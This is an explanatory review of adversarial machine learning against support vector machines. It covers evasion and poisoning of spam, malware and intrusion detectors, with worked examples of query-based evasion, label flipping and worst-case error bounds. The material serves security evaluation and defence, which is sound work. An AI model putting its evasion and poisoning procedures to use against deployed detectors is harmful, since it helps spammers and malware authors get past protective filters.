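# Measuring the security of support vector machines when an attacker manipulates training or test data

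## How a support vector machine learns, and where an attacker can interfere

A support vector machine (SVM) learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of numbers, called features, such as the counts of particular words in an email. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) gave the method a general form that can handle data in which the two classes overlap, and engineers later used SVMs in spam filters, malware detectors and systems that monitor computer networks for intruders. These systems face attackers who want the classifier to fail and can often alter the data it receives. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how much damage such attackers can do.

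Designers usually judge an SVM by its error rate on labelled examples held out of training. This error rate predicts how the SVM will perform on more data of the same kind, but not on data an attacker has chosen. Understanding why requires some of the SVM's mathematics.

### The boundary and the penalty

In the simplest case the SVM computes a score, the discriminant function

g(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per feature and b is an offset. The sign of g(x) gives the class, and in the detection examples positive means malicious. The inputs with g(x) = 0 form a flat boundary between the classes. Each training point xᵢ carries a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, so the product yᵢ g(xᵢ) is positive when the SVM gets that point right, and it grows as the point lies deeper on its own side.

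Many boundaries may separate the same training points. The SVM takes the one with the widest margin, the strip between g(x) = −1 and g(x) = +1, whose width is 2/‖w‖. Small weights therefore mean a wide margin. Real data seldom separate cleanly, which is why Cortes and Vapnik introduced the soft margin: some points may violate the strip, at a price. In the form that most security research uses, training means choosing w and b to minimise

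½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

The term inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for a point on or beyond its own edge of the margin and rises in a straight line as the point moves towards the wrong side. The constant C, which the designer picks, sets the weight of these violations against the width of the margin. (Cortes and Vapnik mostly worked with the square of the summed violations and left the plain sum to an appendix. The difference matters below.)

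Suppose a spam filter uses only x, the number of suspicious words in an email. It trains on two legitimate emails with 0 and 2 such words, and two spam emails with 4 and 6. With C = 1, the solution is g(x) = x − 3. The boundary is at three words, the margin extends from two to four, and no training email violates the margin.

### Kernels

The same problem has a second form, the dual, with one coefficient αᵢ for each training point instead of one weight for each feature. Training then means minimising

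½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C for every point and Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0. The resulting score is

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

For the flat boundary, k(x, xᵢ) is just the inner product x·xᵢ. But the training data enter the dual only through k, so the designer can swap in another function, provided that it equals an inner product after some mapping of the inputs to another space. Such a function is a kernel. A flat boundary in the other space can be a curved one among the original inputs, and nobody has to carry out the mapping. Three kernels recur in the attacks:

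- linear: k(x, xᵢ) = x·xᵢ
- polynomial of degree p: k(x, xᵢ) = (x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ
- RBF (radial basis function): k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is 1 when the two inputs coincide and fades towards 0 with distance, faster for larger γ

Cortes and Vapnik measured the benefit of polynomial kernels on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, each a grid of 256 pixels. A linear SVM misclassified 12.0% of the digits, while an SVM with a polynomial kernel of degree 2 misclassified 4.7%. At degree 7 the implied feature space has about 10¹⁶ dimensions, yet the error was only 4.3%.

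### Which training points hold the boundary in place

At the solution, every training point falls into one of three groups. Cauwenberghs and Poggio derive this split in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* from the conditions that any optimum of the dual must satisfy. The group names below come from *Incremental and Decremental Learning for Linear SVMs* (2007).

| Kind of point | Where it lies | Its coefficient |
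|---|---|---|
| Margin vector | on the edge of the margin, yᵢ g(xᵢ) = 1 | between 0 and C |
| Error vector | inside the margin or on the wrong side, yᵢ g(xᵢ) < 1 | exactly C |
| Reserve vector | beyond the margin, yᵢ g(xᵢ) > 1 | exactly 0 |

Error vectors include points that are inside the margin but on the correct side of the boundary, so some of them are correctly classified. A reserve vector has a coefficient of zero, so it drops out of the formula for g(x). In the toy filter, the emails with two and four suspicious words are margin vectors, each with a coefficient of ½, and the other two are reserve vectors. The boundary would still be at three suspicious words if the spam message with six had contained sixty.

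The solution depends on only a few training points, the ones with non-zero coefficients. When Cortes and Vapnik trained ten classifiers, one per digit, on 60,000 images with a polynomial kernel of degree 4, each classifier had between 989 and 2,765 such points, or 1.6% to 4.6% of the set. If an attacker adds a point that lies beyond the margin, its coefficient is zero and the solution doesn't change. Cauwenberghs and Poggio's procedure for updating an SVM with one new point checks for this first, and stops if the point lies beyond the margin.

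An attacker can also do damage by tampering with a reserve vector, even though it had no influence on the classifier beforehand. If the attacker relabels the six-word spam message, which is a reserve vector, as legitimate, the four-word spam message has legitimate emails on both sides and no threshold separates the classes. The minimum of the training problem moves to w = 0 and b = −1, so every email scores −1 and the filter lets all spam through. The changed label is a quarter of the data here, so the effect is far larger than one should expect from changing one label among thousands.

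The other consequence is that, with the plain hinge loss, no coefficient can exceed the ceiling C, however badly its point fits the rest. (The squared penalty has no fixed ceiling.) A training point's own term in the score is therefore never larger than C times the size of k(x, xᵢ). For the RBF kernel, which never exceeds 1, the term is at most C. The limit is weaker for the linear kernel, because x·xᵢ grows with the length of xᵢ and an attacker may be free to place a point very far out.

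A new training point also affects the classifier by changing other points' coefficients. The coefficients must keep satisfying Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0 and the margin vectors must stay on the margin, so as the new point's coefficient rises, the margin vectors' coefficients must shift, and old points may move from one group to another. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) cite earlier results from robust statistics that bound the influence of small changes in the training data when the kernel is bounded. A bounded kernel therefore gives some protection, but these results concern small perturbations, and an attacker may control a sizeable share of the data.

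### Why the SVM became the standard test case

Security systems used to rely mostly on signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known attacks. Attackers could evade them by slightly changing their code, so designers added machine learning to catch unseen variants. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) counts SVMs among the most successful techniques for this purpose in spam, intrusion and malware detection. A weakness in SVMs could therefore affect systems that people might deploy.

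Support vector machines were also mathematically convenient to study, though the same properties help an attacker as much as an analyst. The training problem is convex, so the training procedure cannot get stuck in a false minimum. If the error rises after someone tampers with the data, the researcher can attribute the rise to the tampering rather than to an unlucky training run. The conditions in the table describe exactly how the solution responds when one point changes. And g(x) has a simple derivative for each of the three kernels, so one can calculate which change to an input lowers its score fastest.

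### The assumption that an attacker breaks

SVM training, like most machine learning, assumes that the training data and the data the SVM later classifies come from the same distribution, with the same mix of classes and the same kinds of input in each class. The usual ways of estimating error also depend on this assumption. In k-fold cross-validation, the designer splits the labelled data into k parts, trains on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, repeats this for each part and averages the results. The average is a fair estimate of future error as long as future data resemble the labelled data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017; first published in a journal in 2014) conclude in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that this approach cannot measure security, because an adaptive attacker changes the distribution in ways the designer cannot predict.

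Cortes and Vapnik cite an error bound for training data that a hyperplane separates without error. The expected probability of error on a new example is at most the expected number of support vectors (the points that fix the margin) divided by the number of training points. If support vectors are expected to make up a few per cent of the training data, the bound is also a few per cent. It applies only to new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover an attacker's examples.

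An attacker can break the assumption in two ways. In evasion, the attacker changes only the inputs to the trained classifier, so that malicious ones receive a negative score. For example, a spammer might write "che4p" for "cheap". In poisoning, the attacker changes the training data by inserting points or flipping labels, so that the classifier learned from the data performs worse. Finer classifications of attackers exist, but most work on SVM security falls under one of these two.

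Poisoning requires access to the training set, which many deployed systems provide. Xiao and colleagues mention spam filters that learn from their users' reports, where an attacker needs only an account, and PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that lets users correct its classifications. Poisoning also undermines cross-validation, which evasion does not. If the attacker's points are already in the data when the designer splits it, they end up in the test parts as well as the training parts, so the designer is checking the classifier partly against data the attacker has manipulated.

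### Image spam

Image spam is an example of evasion outside the laboratory. Filters had become effective at analysing the text of emails, so spammers put their message into an attached picture. Biggio and colleagues date the trick to 2006 in their 2014 chapter, while Biggio and Roli (2017) date it to 2005 in *Wild Patterns*. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* reports that image spam grew from 10% to 35% of all spam during 2006.

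*Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (Fumera, Pillai and Roli, 2006) proposed extracting the words from spam images with optical character recognition (OCR) and passing them to an ordinary text classifier. Other designers stored signatures of known spam images. *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) describes how spammers defeated the signatures by altering each image at random, and defeated the OCR by obscuring the lettering. The noise looked much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out spam robots. Researchers then trained classifiers on visual features of the images, and a note published by the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) suggested looking for the noise instead of the words underneath.

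At every stage, a cross-validated error rate would have measured the filter's performance on spam that spammers were about to stop sending. Spammers are still adapting and now hide text in an email's formatting code. To counter this, the filter described in *VBSF* (2025) renders the email as an image, as its reader would see it, then applies OCR.

Image spam declined after 2007, but the reason is uncertain. The new filters may have helped, but images also took longer to produce and more bandwidth to send. Biggio and colleagues add that spammers' next option, imitating legitimate photographs, would have required more colours and larger files, raising costs further. Cost limits an attacker's options, so any measure of security has to quantify that limit.

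### Budget, worst-case error and the curve

The attack budget is a number that limits how much an attacker can change. For evasion, it is the maximum distance between the original input and the altered one, often written d_max. This distance can be the number of words changed in an email or keywords added to a PDF file. For poisoning, the budget is the maximum number or share of training points that the attacker may insert or relabel. The worst-case error is the highest error that any attack within the budget can cause.

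Suppose the toy filter uses its original rule, g(x) = x − 3, and two new spam messages arrive with four and six suspicious words. If the spammer can disguise one word per message, the filter still catches both, since the three words left in the first message give a score of zero, which counts as spam. If the spammer can disguise two or three words, the first message gets through and the filter misses half the spam. With four disguised words, both get through. Plotting the share of missed spam against the spammer's budget, the number of words he can disguise per message, gives a security evaluation curve, which here rises in steps from 0% to 50% to 100%. The ordinary test error is only the curve's value at a budget of zero. Biggio and Roli stress that a classifier that is more accurate than another without an attack may fail sooner under one.

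The toy staircase is exact because anyone can check every possible edit. That is infeasible with thousands of features and a curved boundary, so the researcher has to search for a damaging attack. The true worst case is at least as bad as the attack the search finds, and may be worse. Biggio and Roli describe attacks with perfect knowledge of the classifier as giving an upper bound on the loss of performance. That holds only if the search finds the most damaging attack, and gradient descent can stop short of it, as the 2014 chapter notes of its own search. Showing that damage cannot exceed some level requires a proof that covers every attack within the budget. Such limits are easiest to prove for linear classifiers, because the effects of the changed features on the score add up.

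## Early formal measures of worst-case error for linear classifiers

A linear score sums the effects of changed features, so one can calculate the worst case at test time exactly, without searching for attacks.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose an attacker adds a vector of changes δ to a malicious input x. The new score is

g(x + δ) = g(x) + w·δ

and the attacker wants w·δ to be as negative as the budget permits. Let the budget e limit the p-norm of the changes, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σⱼ |δⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Hölder's inequality then limits the effect on the score:

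|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm ‖w‖_q is the dual of the p-norm. For any w there is some δ that turns the inequality into an equality, so the lowest score within the attacker's reach is exactly

g(x) − e‖w‖_q

and the distance from x to the boundary is g(x)/‖w‖_q. If the budget exceeds this distance, the attacker can evade the classifier. If it doesn't, no attack works.

Dividing the score of every malicious test input by ‖w‖_q also gives the whole security evaluation curve, because the worst-case share of missed inputs at budget e is the share with a distance below e. For a linear classifier, the greatest damage an attack can achieve therefore equals the lowest upper bound a proof can establish.

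A spam filter might have four features, each equal to 1 if a particular word is in the email and 0 if it isn't. The weights are +2 for "cheap", +1 for "pills", −1.5 for "meeting" and −1 for "regards", and the bias is b = −0.7. A message containing only the first two words scores 2 + 1 − 0.7 = 2.3, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score falls to 0.8 and the filter still blocks the message. If he also adds "regards", the score falls to −0.2 and the message gets through.

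The distance of the original message from the boundary depends on how one measures the changes:

| Budget | What it limits | Dual norm of w | Distance | Cheapest route to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | the sum of all changes | largest weight, 2 | 1.15 | lower "cheap" by 1.15 |
| 2-norm | the straight-line distance | √8.25 ≈ 2.87 | 0.80 | change each feature in proportion to its weight |
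| maximum norm | the largest single change | sum of the weights' sizes, 5.5 | 0.42 | change every feature by 0.42 |

These distances are in different units, so the smallest of them doesn't indicate the easiest attack. The smallest 1-norm change is also impossible for a real email, since it would leave −0.15 in a feature that can only be 0 or 1. Binary features give the attacker fewer options than the formula allows, so the distance becomes a lower bound on the change needed. Because 1.15 is more than 1, adding or removing a single word can't get the message through, and the spammer's two additions show that two changes are enough.

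The choice of norm matters more as the number of features grows. If a filter has 10,000 features, each weighted +0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who wants to lower a score by 1 needs changes that sum to 100, which might mean adding or removing a hundred words. But if the features are continuous and the budget limits only the largest change, shifting every feature by 0.01 has the same effect. The same filter can therefore look very secure or very fragile, depending on which budget describes the real attacker. The SVM's penalty on ‖w‖ suits a 2-norm budget, and later defences change the penalty to suit other budgets.

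### Putting a price on each change

A norm does not determine how large an attacker's budget should be, and an unweighted norm treats changes to all features equally. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) instead models spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. Each change to a feature costs the spammer a stated amount, and each spam message that gets through earns him a stated amount. He disguises a message only if the cheapest successful disguise costs less than he gains from it, so his gain limits his budget. Biggio and Roli trace the field of adversarial machine learning back to this paper.

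The filter in the game is naive Bayes, which estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per word, so naive Bayes is a linear classifier, though it gets its weights by a different method from the SVM. The attacker's best disguise is the set of changes that lowers the score enough at the least total cost. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem and is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. But dynamic programming finds a near-exact answer if the scores are rounded to a grid, and this took less than 5 milliseconds per email in two of the three spam scenarios that Dalvi and colleagues tried.

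They also worked out the filter's best response. When a message looks legitimate, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have disguised as this one, and counts the total as evidence of spam. In practice it estimates the sum, since there may be exponentially many of these messages. The calculation assumes that each side knows the other's costs and gains, that the spammer expects an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and that nobody has tampered with the training data.

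One test set was Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 for each added word, so he could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. Under the same attack, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked two. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

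The figure of 481 is a true worst case, because the attack exists and the filter can do no worse. The figure of 93 is much weaker evidence, because Dalvi and colleagues tested the second filter on the same attack they had built it to counter, and the spammer didn't get to respond. When they ran the game for more rounds, with the spammer always modelling his opponent as naive Bayes, the filter's performance in the word-adding scenario alternated between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam, so he dropped them in the next, after which they looked innocent again and he went back to them. The adversary-aware filter still did much better than the ordinary one in every round. Whether such games have a stable solution in general remained an open question, and Dalvi and colleagues listed the extension to SVMs as future work.

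### An attacker who can only send queries

A spammer rarely knows the weights of the filter he wants to beat, but he can open an account behind it, send test messages and see which ones arrive. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many such queries he needs to reach his goal. Each departure from his ideal message carries a penalty, and he wants a message that gets through with close to the minimum possible penalty. He knows the features, has one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can query any combination of feature values.

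If the features are continuous, he can get within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the minimum cost. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. The attack goes as follows:

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the accepted message. At some point the verdict flips, and the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight.
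2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message lies almost on the boundary, then move it one unit away.
3. From there, measure how far each other feature must move to flip the verdict again. A short distance means a large weight, so this gives all the weights relative to the first.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, until the message gets through.

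The last step uses the 1-norm case of the distance formula, with a separate penalty rate for changes to each feature. The feature with the highest ratio gives the largest change in the classifier's score per unit of penalty.

Binary features are harder because the attacker can't approach the decision boundary in small steps. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can affect the classification is NP-complete. Their proof gives that feature a tiny weight and every other feature an integer weight. The feature then matters only if some subset of the other weights adds up exactly to the classifier's threshold. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

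The attacker can succeed without knowing all this. If every change counts equally, a simple procedure always finds an evading message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from the accepted message and undoes each difference from the ideal message if the classifier still accepts the result. It then tries to replace pairs of the remaining changes with a single other change, and repeats both steps until nothing improves. If some evading message needed fewer than half as many changes as the current one, its most helpful change would have to contribute more to evasion than the current message's two least helpful changes combined, so the procedure could still replace two changes with one.

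In the four-word filter, let the ideal message be "cheap pills" and the accepted one "meeting regards", which scores −3.2. The attacker restores "cheap" (−1.2) and then "pills" (−0.2), and the filter accepts both versions. It would now block the message if he removed "meeting" or "regards", so he keeps both. Two more queries show that he can't replace these two additions with a single deletion of "cheap" or "pills". He has found an evasion with the fewest word changes without learning any weights. If he had tried the words in the opposite order, he would have ended up with an empty email, which also differs from the ideal message by two words but doesn't advertise anything. A realistic cost function would assign a high cost to deleting "cheap" and "pills", but Lowd and Meek's guarantee for binary features covers only uniform costs.

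Lowd and Meek tested the procedure on two linear filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. The attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words. Across 1,000 runs per filter, the median successful attack changed 23 words for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy, which was 14% and 17% more than the optimum. The worst attack changed 50% more words than the optimum, well within the theoretical limit of 100%. Lowd and Meek attribute the smaller number of changes needed to evade the maximum entropy filter to its having more large weights, which is consistent with the dual norm for a 1-norm budget.

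The number of queries was a bigger obstacle for a spammer, with medians of 261,000 against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced these to 25,000 and 10,000, and required changing only a few more words per message. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, the attacker never found a feature that changed the classifier's decision, and Lowd and Meek excluded these runs from the medians. They thought a real spammer would get around this by changing the subject line or starting from another pair of emails.

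None of this depends on how the weights were set. Lowd and Meek mention linear SVMs among the classifiers their analysis covers, although they didn't attack one.

### From flat boundaries to convex ones

When features are continuous, Lowd and Meek's attacker first reconstructs the classifier and then evades it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) showed that the attacker can evade the classifier without reconstructing it, and that the boundary doesn't have to be flat. The results cover any classifier for which one of the two classes is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two inputs in the class stays inside it. These include linear classifiers, for which both classes are convex, and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere and flag the rest.

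The attack is easiest to follow when the malicious class is convex and the attacker uses the 1-norm to measure distance from his ideal input. All inputs within distance C form a diamond-shaped region around the ideal input, with two corners for each of the D features. He queries all the corners. If the classifier flags them all, convexity guarantees that it flags the whole region, so no evasion lies within distance C. If one corner gets through, he has an evasion at distance C. Either result narrows the range for the minimum distance, and he repeats the test with a new C within that range.

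If C⁻ is the cost of the cheapest evasion known at the start and C⁺ is a cost below which no evasion exists, the number of rounds needed to get within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum is

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

L grows very slowly. With a thousandfold gap between the limits and a tolerance of 1%, L is only 10, so the search needs at most 2 × 1,000 × 10 = 20,000 queries for 1,000 features. Nelson and colleagues reduced the order of growth from L·D to L + √L·D by searching a single direction for several steps before checking the others, which also improves on Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers. They also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L, so there isn't much room for improvement.

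When the malicious class is convex and the 2-norm measures distance from the message the attacker wants to send, the number of queries he needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. A ball has no corners to check, and covering its surface in a high-dimensional space takes a vast number of points. This doesn't make the classifiers secure, because the result concerns an attacker who must guarantee a near-optimal evasion for every classifier in the family using queries alone. He may accept an evasion farther from his ideal message, or already know something about the classifier. However, the theory also makes an assumption in the attacker's favor, that he can send unlimited queries at any point in feature space. Nelson and colleagues point out that sending many queries close to the message he wants to send would also make his intentions easier to infer.

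### Training against the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, incorporated the worst case into SVM training. Their adversary can delete (set to zero) up to K features from each input, and may choose different features for each input. The deletions could come from a spammer who leaves out words that would identify a message as spam, or from dead pixels in a camera.

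For a linear score the worst deletion is easy to find. Feature j contributes y wⱼ xⱼ towards the correct classification of an input with label y, so the adversary removes the K features that contribute most. If s is the sum of their contributions, the worst-case hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y g(x) + s)

In the four-word filter, the message "cheap pills" normally has a loss of zero because its score of 2.3 is beyond the margin. With K = 1, the adversary deletes "cheap", which lowers the score to 0.3 and raises the loss to 0.7. With K = 2, the adversary deletes both words, which lowers the score to −0.7 and raises the loss to 1.7.

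Globerson and Roweis trained their classifier, FDROP, by minimising the usual SVM objective with this loss in place of the ordinary one. The worst deletion changes whenever the weights do, but the choice of K features is a linear program, and replacing it with its dual turns the whole problem into a single convex quadratic program, as in a standard SVM. This program is much larger, because the number of variables grows with the number of training examples times the number of features, instead of with their sum. In 2006 this limited the method to about a thousand of each.

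An adversary who must delete the same K features from every input, as when a sensor fails permanently, is weaker but harder to handle. The training problem is still convex, but Globerson and Roweis knew of no more efficient way to find the worst deletion than trying every set of K features.

In their first experiment with real data, they trained FDROP and a linear SVM to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, using only 50 images of each digit. They chose twelve pairs on which the SVM had an error rate above 5%. When they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images, FDROP's error rose less than the SVM's. The adversarial deletions that FDROP guards against in training look very different from random ones. Deleting 50 pixels this way made a five resemble a three and an eight resemble a five.

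In spam filtering, FDROP beat the SVM on a public set of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, even when no features were deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the SVM may have overfitted the 50 training emails, or that the nature of the spam had changed. On emails from one of the researchers' mailboxes, with 185 features, FDROP was better for up to 20 deletions. With more deletions, neither classifier did better than assigning every email to the more common class.

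The deletions in the test data were random, so these experiments don't measure worst-case error. This is also why the best value of K in training was lower than the number of features deleted at test time. For fours and sevens with 50 missing pixels, it was 25. Globerson and Roweis also tuned both classifiers on held-out data damaged in the same way as the test data, which a designer can't do for an attack that hasn't happened yet. FDROP's guarantee covers only the training set. The hinge loss is never smaller than the number of errors, so its worst-case total is an upper limit on the training errors that deleting any K features per input can cause.

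Protection against deletions may also not extend to other attack budgets. For the filter with 10,000 tiny weights, losing a few words barely changes its score, but a small shift in every feature changes it greatly.

### A limit for every learner with contaminated training data

Research on malicious training data predates this work. Valiant introduced a formal theory of learning from examples in 1984 and extended it in 1985 to examples that an adversary may have corrupted. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li worked out how much corruption any learning method can tolerate.

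In Kearns and Li's model, each time the learner requests a training example, an adversary supplies it with fixed probability b. The adversary can choose any input and any label. He has unlimited computing power and knows the correct classification rule, the distribution of the honest data and the current state of the learner. For every rule in some class and every distribution, the learner must, with high probability, produce a classifier with low error on honest data. Kearns and Li measure the error on positive and negative examples separately and require both to be low.

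The limit that follows from their analysis is strikingly simple. No learner can guarantee an error below

b/(1 − b)

for any non-trivial class of rules. With 10% contamination this is 11.1%, with 20% it is 25%, and with one third it is 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. More data doesn't help, as *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* stresses in giving the equivalent form: a learner cannot guarantee error ε once the share of malicious examples reaches ε/(1 + ε).

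A simplified version with a single source of emails shows where the number comes from. Suppose that a pharmacy newsletter makes up one ninth of all honest email, and that nothing else in the data reveals whether it is spam. The attacker controls 10% of the training set, so correctly labeled copies of the newsletter make up one ninth of the remaining 90%, or 10% of the whole. The attacker fills his share with copies that have the wrong label. The training set now contains as many copies marked as spam as marked as legitimate, and it would look the same if the correct label were the opposite one. Whichever label the learner assigns to the newsletter, it is wrong in one of the two cases and misclassifies one ninth of honest email. In general, if the newsletter makes up a share ε of honest email, the attacker needs his share b to equal (1 − b)ε, which gives ε = b/(1 − b).

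The attacker in this argument only submits ordinary messages with false labels and does not use his unlimited computing power. He needs a kind of input that is common enough to matter and whose class the learner cannot infer from other examples.

It is easy to read too much into the limit. An attacker with 10% of the data won't necessarily cause an 11% error, because the honest data may contain no ambiguity for him to exploit. Nor does an SVM's error necessarily stay below 11%. The limit is a floor under what any learner can promise, and a particular learner may do far worse. In the toy filter with four training emails, relabelling one of them made the SVM let through all spam, for an error of 50% on a balanced mix of email. For b = 25% the limit is 33%. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the SVM, since the attacker there picked which honest example to spoil. Kearns and Li's basic adversary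 cannot choose when his turn comes, although they note that their results extend to one who can.)

Malicious errors are much harder to tolerate than random ones. In Angluin and Laird's random classification noise model, each label flips independently with a fixed probability, and learning remains possible for any probability below one half. Under malicious errors, the guarantee is worthless by the time the error rate reaches one third. Testing an SVM by flipping labels at random therefore does not measure its security. More recently, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares Valiant's adversary with a stronger one.

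Reaching the limit can be expensive in data and in computation. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that a learner working at a contamination rate Δ below the threshold needs a number of examples on the order of at least

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of rules is. Halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the first term. As for computation, Kearns and Li found efficient algorithms that tolerate the maximum rate for some classes of rules. For others this may be impossible. One example is the class of conjunctions, such as "contains *cheap* and *pills* but not *meeting*", which are a simple kind of linear classifier. Getting close to the maximum rate with an efficient algorithm that outputs a conjunction is at least as hard as improving on the best known approximation for set cover, a standard problem in combinatorial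 optimisation.

### Kernels and the individual SVM

The formula for the distance to the boundary relies on a fixed weight for each feature. An SVM with a polynomial or RBF kernel has such weights only in the space to which the kernel maps the inputs. One can compute a distance to the boundary there, but the attacker changes the original input, and most points in the mapped space don't correspond to any input. In the original input space, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so adding "meeting" might lower one message's score and raise another's.

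Nelson and colleagues' results apply to some curved boundaries, but not when neither class is convex, which can happen when an RBF kernel produces several separate regions of malicious inputs among legitimate ones. Lowd reports a 2013 extension, with Stevens, to classifiers made from unions and intersections of half-spaces, and concludes that non-linear classifiers can be vulnerable to similar attacks. Globerson and Roweis left kernels as an open problem because deleting features changes the kernel function. Lacking an exact formula, researchers later followed the gradient of g(x) to find damaging changes.

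The gap was wider for training data, and it affected linear SVMs too. Kearns and Li's limit depends only on b, so it is the same for any number of training examples, any kernel and any value of C. A designer with a particular training set and SVM cannot use it to find out which inserted point would do the most harm, or how far the error would rise. Answering those questions requires a precise description of the attacker and an attack on that SVM.

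## The evaluation procedure: modelling the attacker and plotting the damage

Between 2006 and 2014, researchers developed a general procedure for measuring how a classifier performs under attack. The designer states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, works out a damaging attack that fits this description, and tests the classifier on the manipulated data. The designer then repeats the test, allowing the attacker to change more each time, and plots the results as a security evaluation curve.

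### A vocabulary for attacks

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. Their running example was a network intrusion detector. The 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues applies the same axes to a detector of malicious PDF files.

Influence describes whether the attacker alters the training data. In a causative attack he does, for example by adding harmless PDFs with features typical of malware so that the detector learns to accept those features. In an exploratory attack he leaves the training data alone and looks for inputs that the trained classifier gets wrong.

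The security violation is the harm the attacker wants to do. He violates integrity if he gets malicious inputs past the classifier, and availability if he causes so many errors that people can no longer use the system normally. In the PDF case, he could violate availability by inserting malware that shares features with ordinary documents, so that the detector blocks ordinary documents too.

Specificity is a matter of degree. A criminal who has to get one particular PDF exploit past the detector needs a targeted attack. If he has a collection of exploits and any of them will do, the attack is indiscriminate.

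Evasion is exploratory and usually violates integrity, while poisoning is causative and can violate either integrity or availability. The type of violation determines which errors the designer should count. In *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), attacks on integrity cause missed malicious inputs and attacks on availability mostly cause false alarms. The 2006 version defined availability attacks by errors of both kinds, so two papers that report an availability attack may not be measuring the same thing.

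*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) contains some early curves of damage against the attacker's budget. One set is for SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam. The attacker sends emails containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words, so the filter learns to associate these words with spam and starts blocking legitimate email. The victim may then switch the filter off, which is what the spammer wants. The curves plot the share of legitimate messages misclassified against the share of the training set that the attacker controls, from 0% to 10%, and show that controlling even a small share has a large effect.

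Another experiment measured the attack in weeks. The attacker wanted a network monitor to miss a later flood of traffic, so he added meaningless traffic while the monitor was learning what was normal, and increased the amount every week. Weekly increases of 5% or 15% made the monitor miss many more floods within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% took much longer to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

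Huang and colleagues also added privacy violations to the taxonomy, and privacy is the third threat in the 2014 chapter, after evasion and poisoning. In a privacy attack, the attacker wants to learn something about the training data, such as one patient's record in the data used to train a cancer detector. This doesn't lower the classifier's accuracy, so a plot of error against budget can't reveal it. Biggio and colleagues protect the training data by adding random noise to the SVM's weights, which can lower accuracy, and a stronger privacy guarantee requires more noise. They knew of no practical privacy attack on an SVM.

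### Simulating the attacker before he arrives

The contest over image spam was a reactive arms race, in which spammers and designers each responded to the other's last move. In a proactive arms race, the designer simulates likely attacks, measures the damage and adds defences before releasing the filter. The designer can't anticipate every attack, but these steps should make weaknesses take more time and skill to find. However, the 2014 chapter mentions abstract models in which a defender who learns from past attacks does about as well as one who prepares for attacks in advance.

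To simulate an attack, the designer needs a more exact description than the taxonomy provides. Biggio and colleagues give one in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, and the chapter applies it to SVMs.

The description starts with the attacker's goal, written as a function to maximise or minimise. For evasion, the chapter assumes that the attacker wants the lowest score he can get, because the designer could defeat one who settled for a score just below zero by making the threshold slightly stricter.

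Next comes his knowledge, under five headings:

1. the training data
2. the features
3. the learning algorithm and the form of its decision function
4. the parameters of the trained classifier, such as a linear SVM's weights
5. feedback, such as the labels that the classifier gives to inputs he submits

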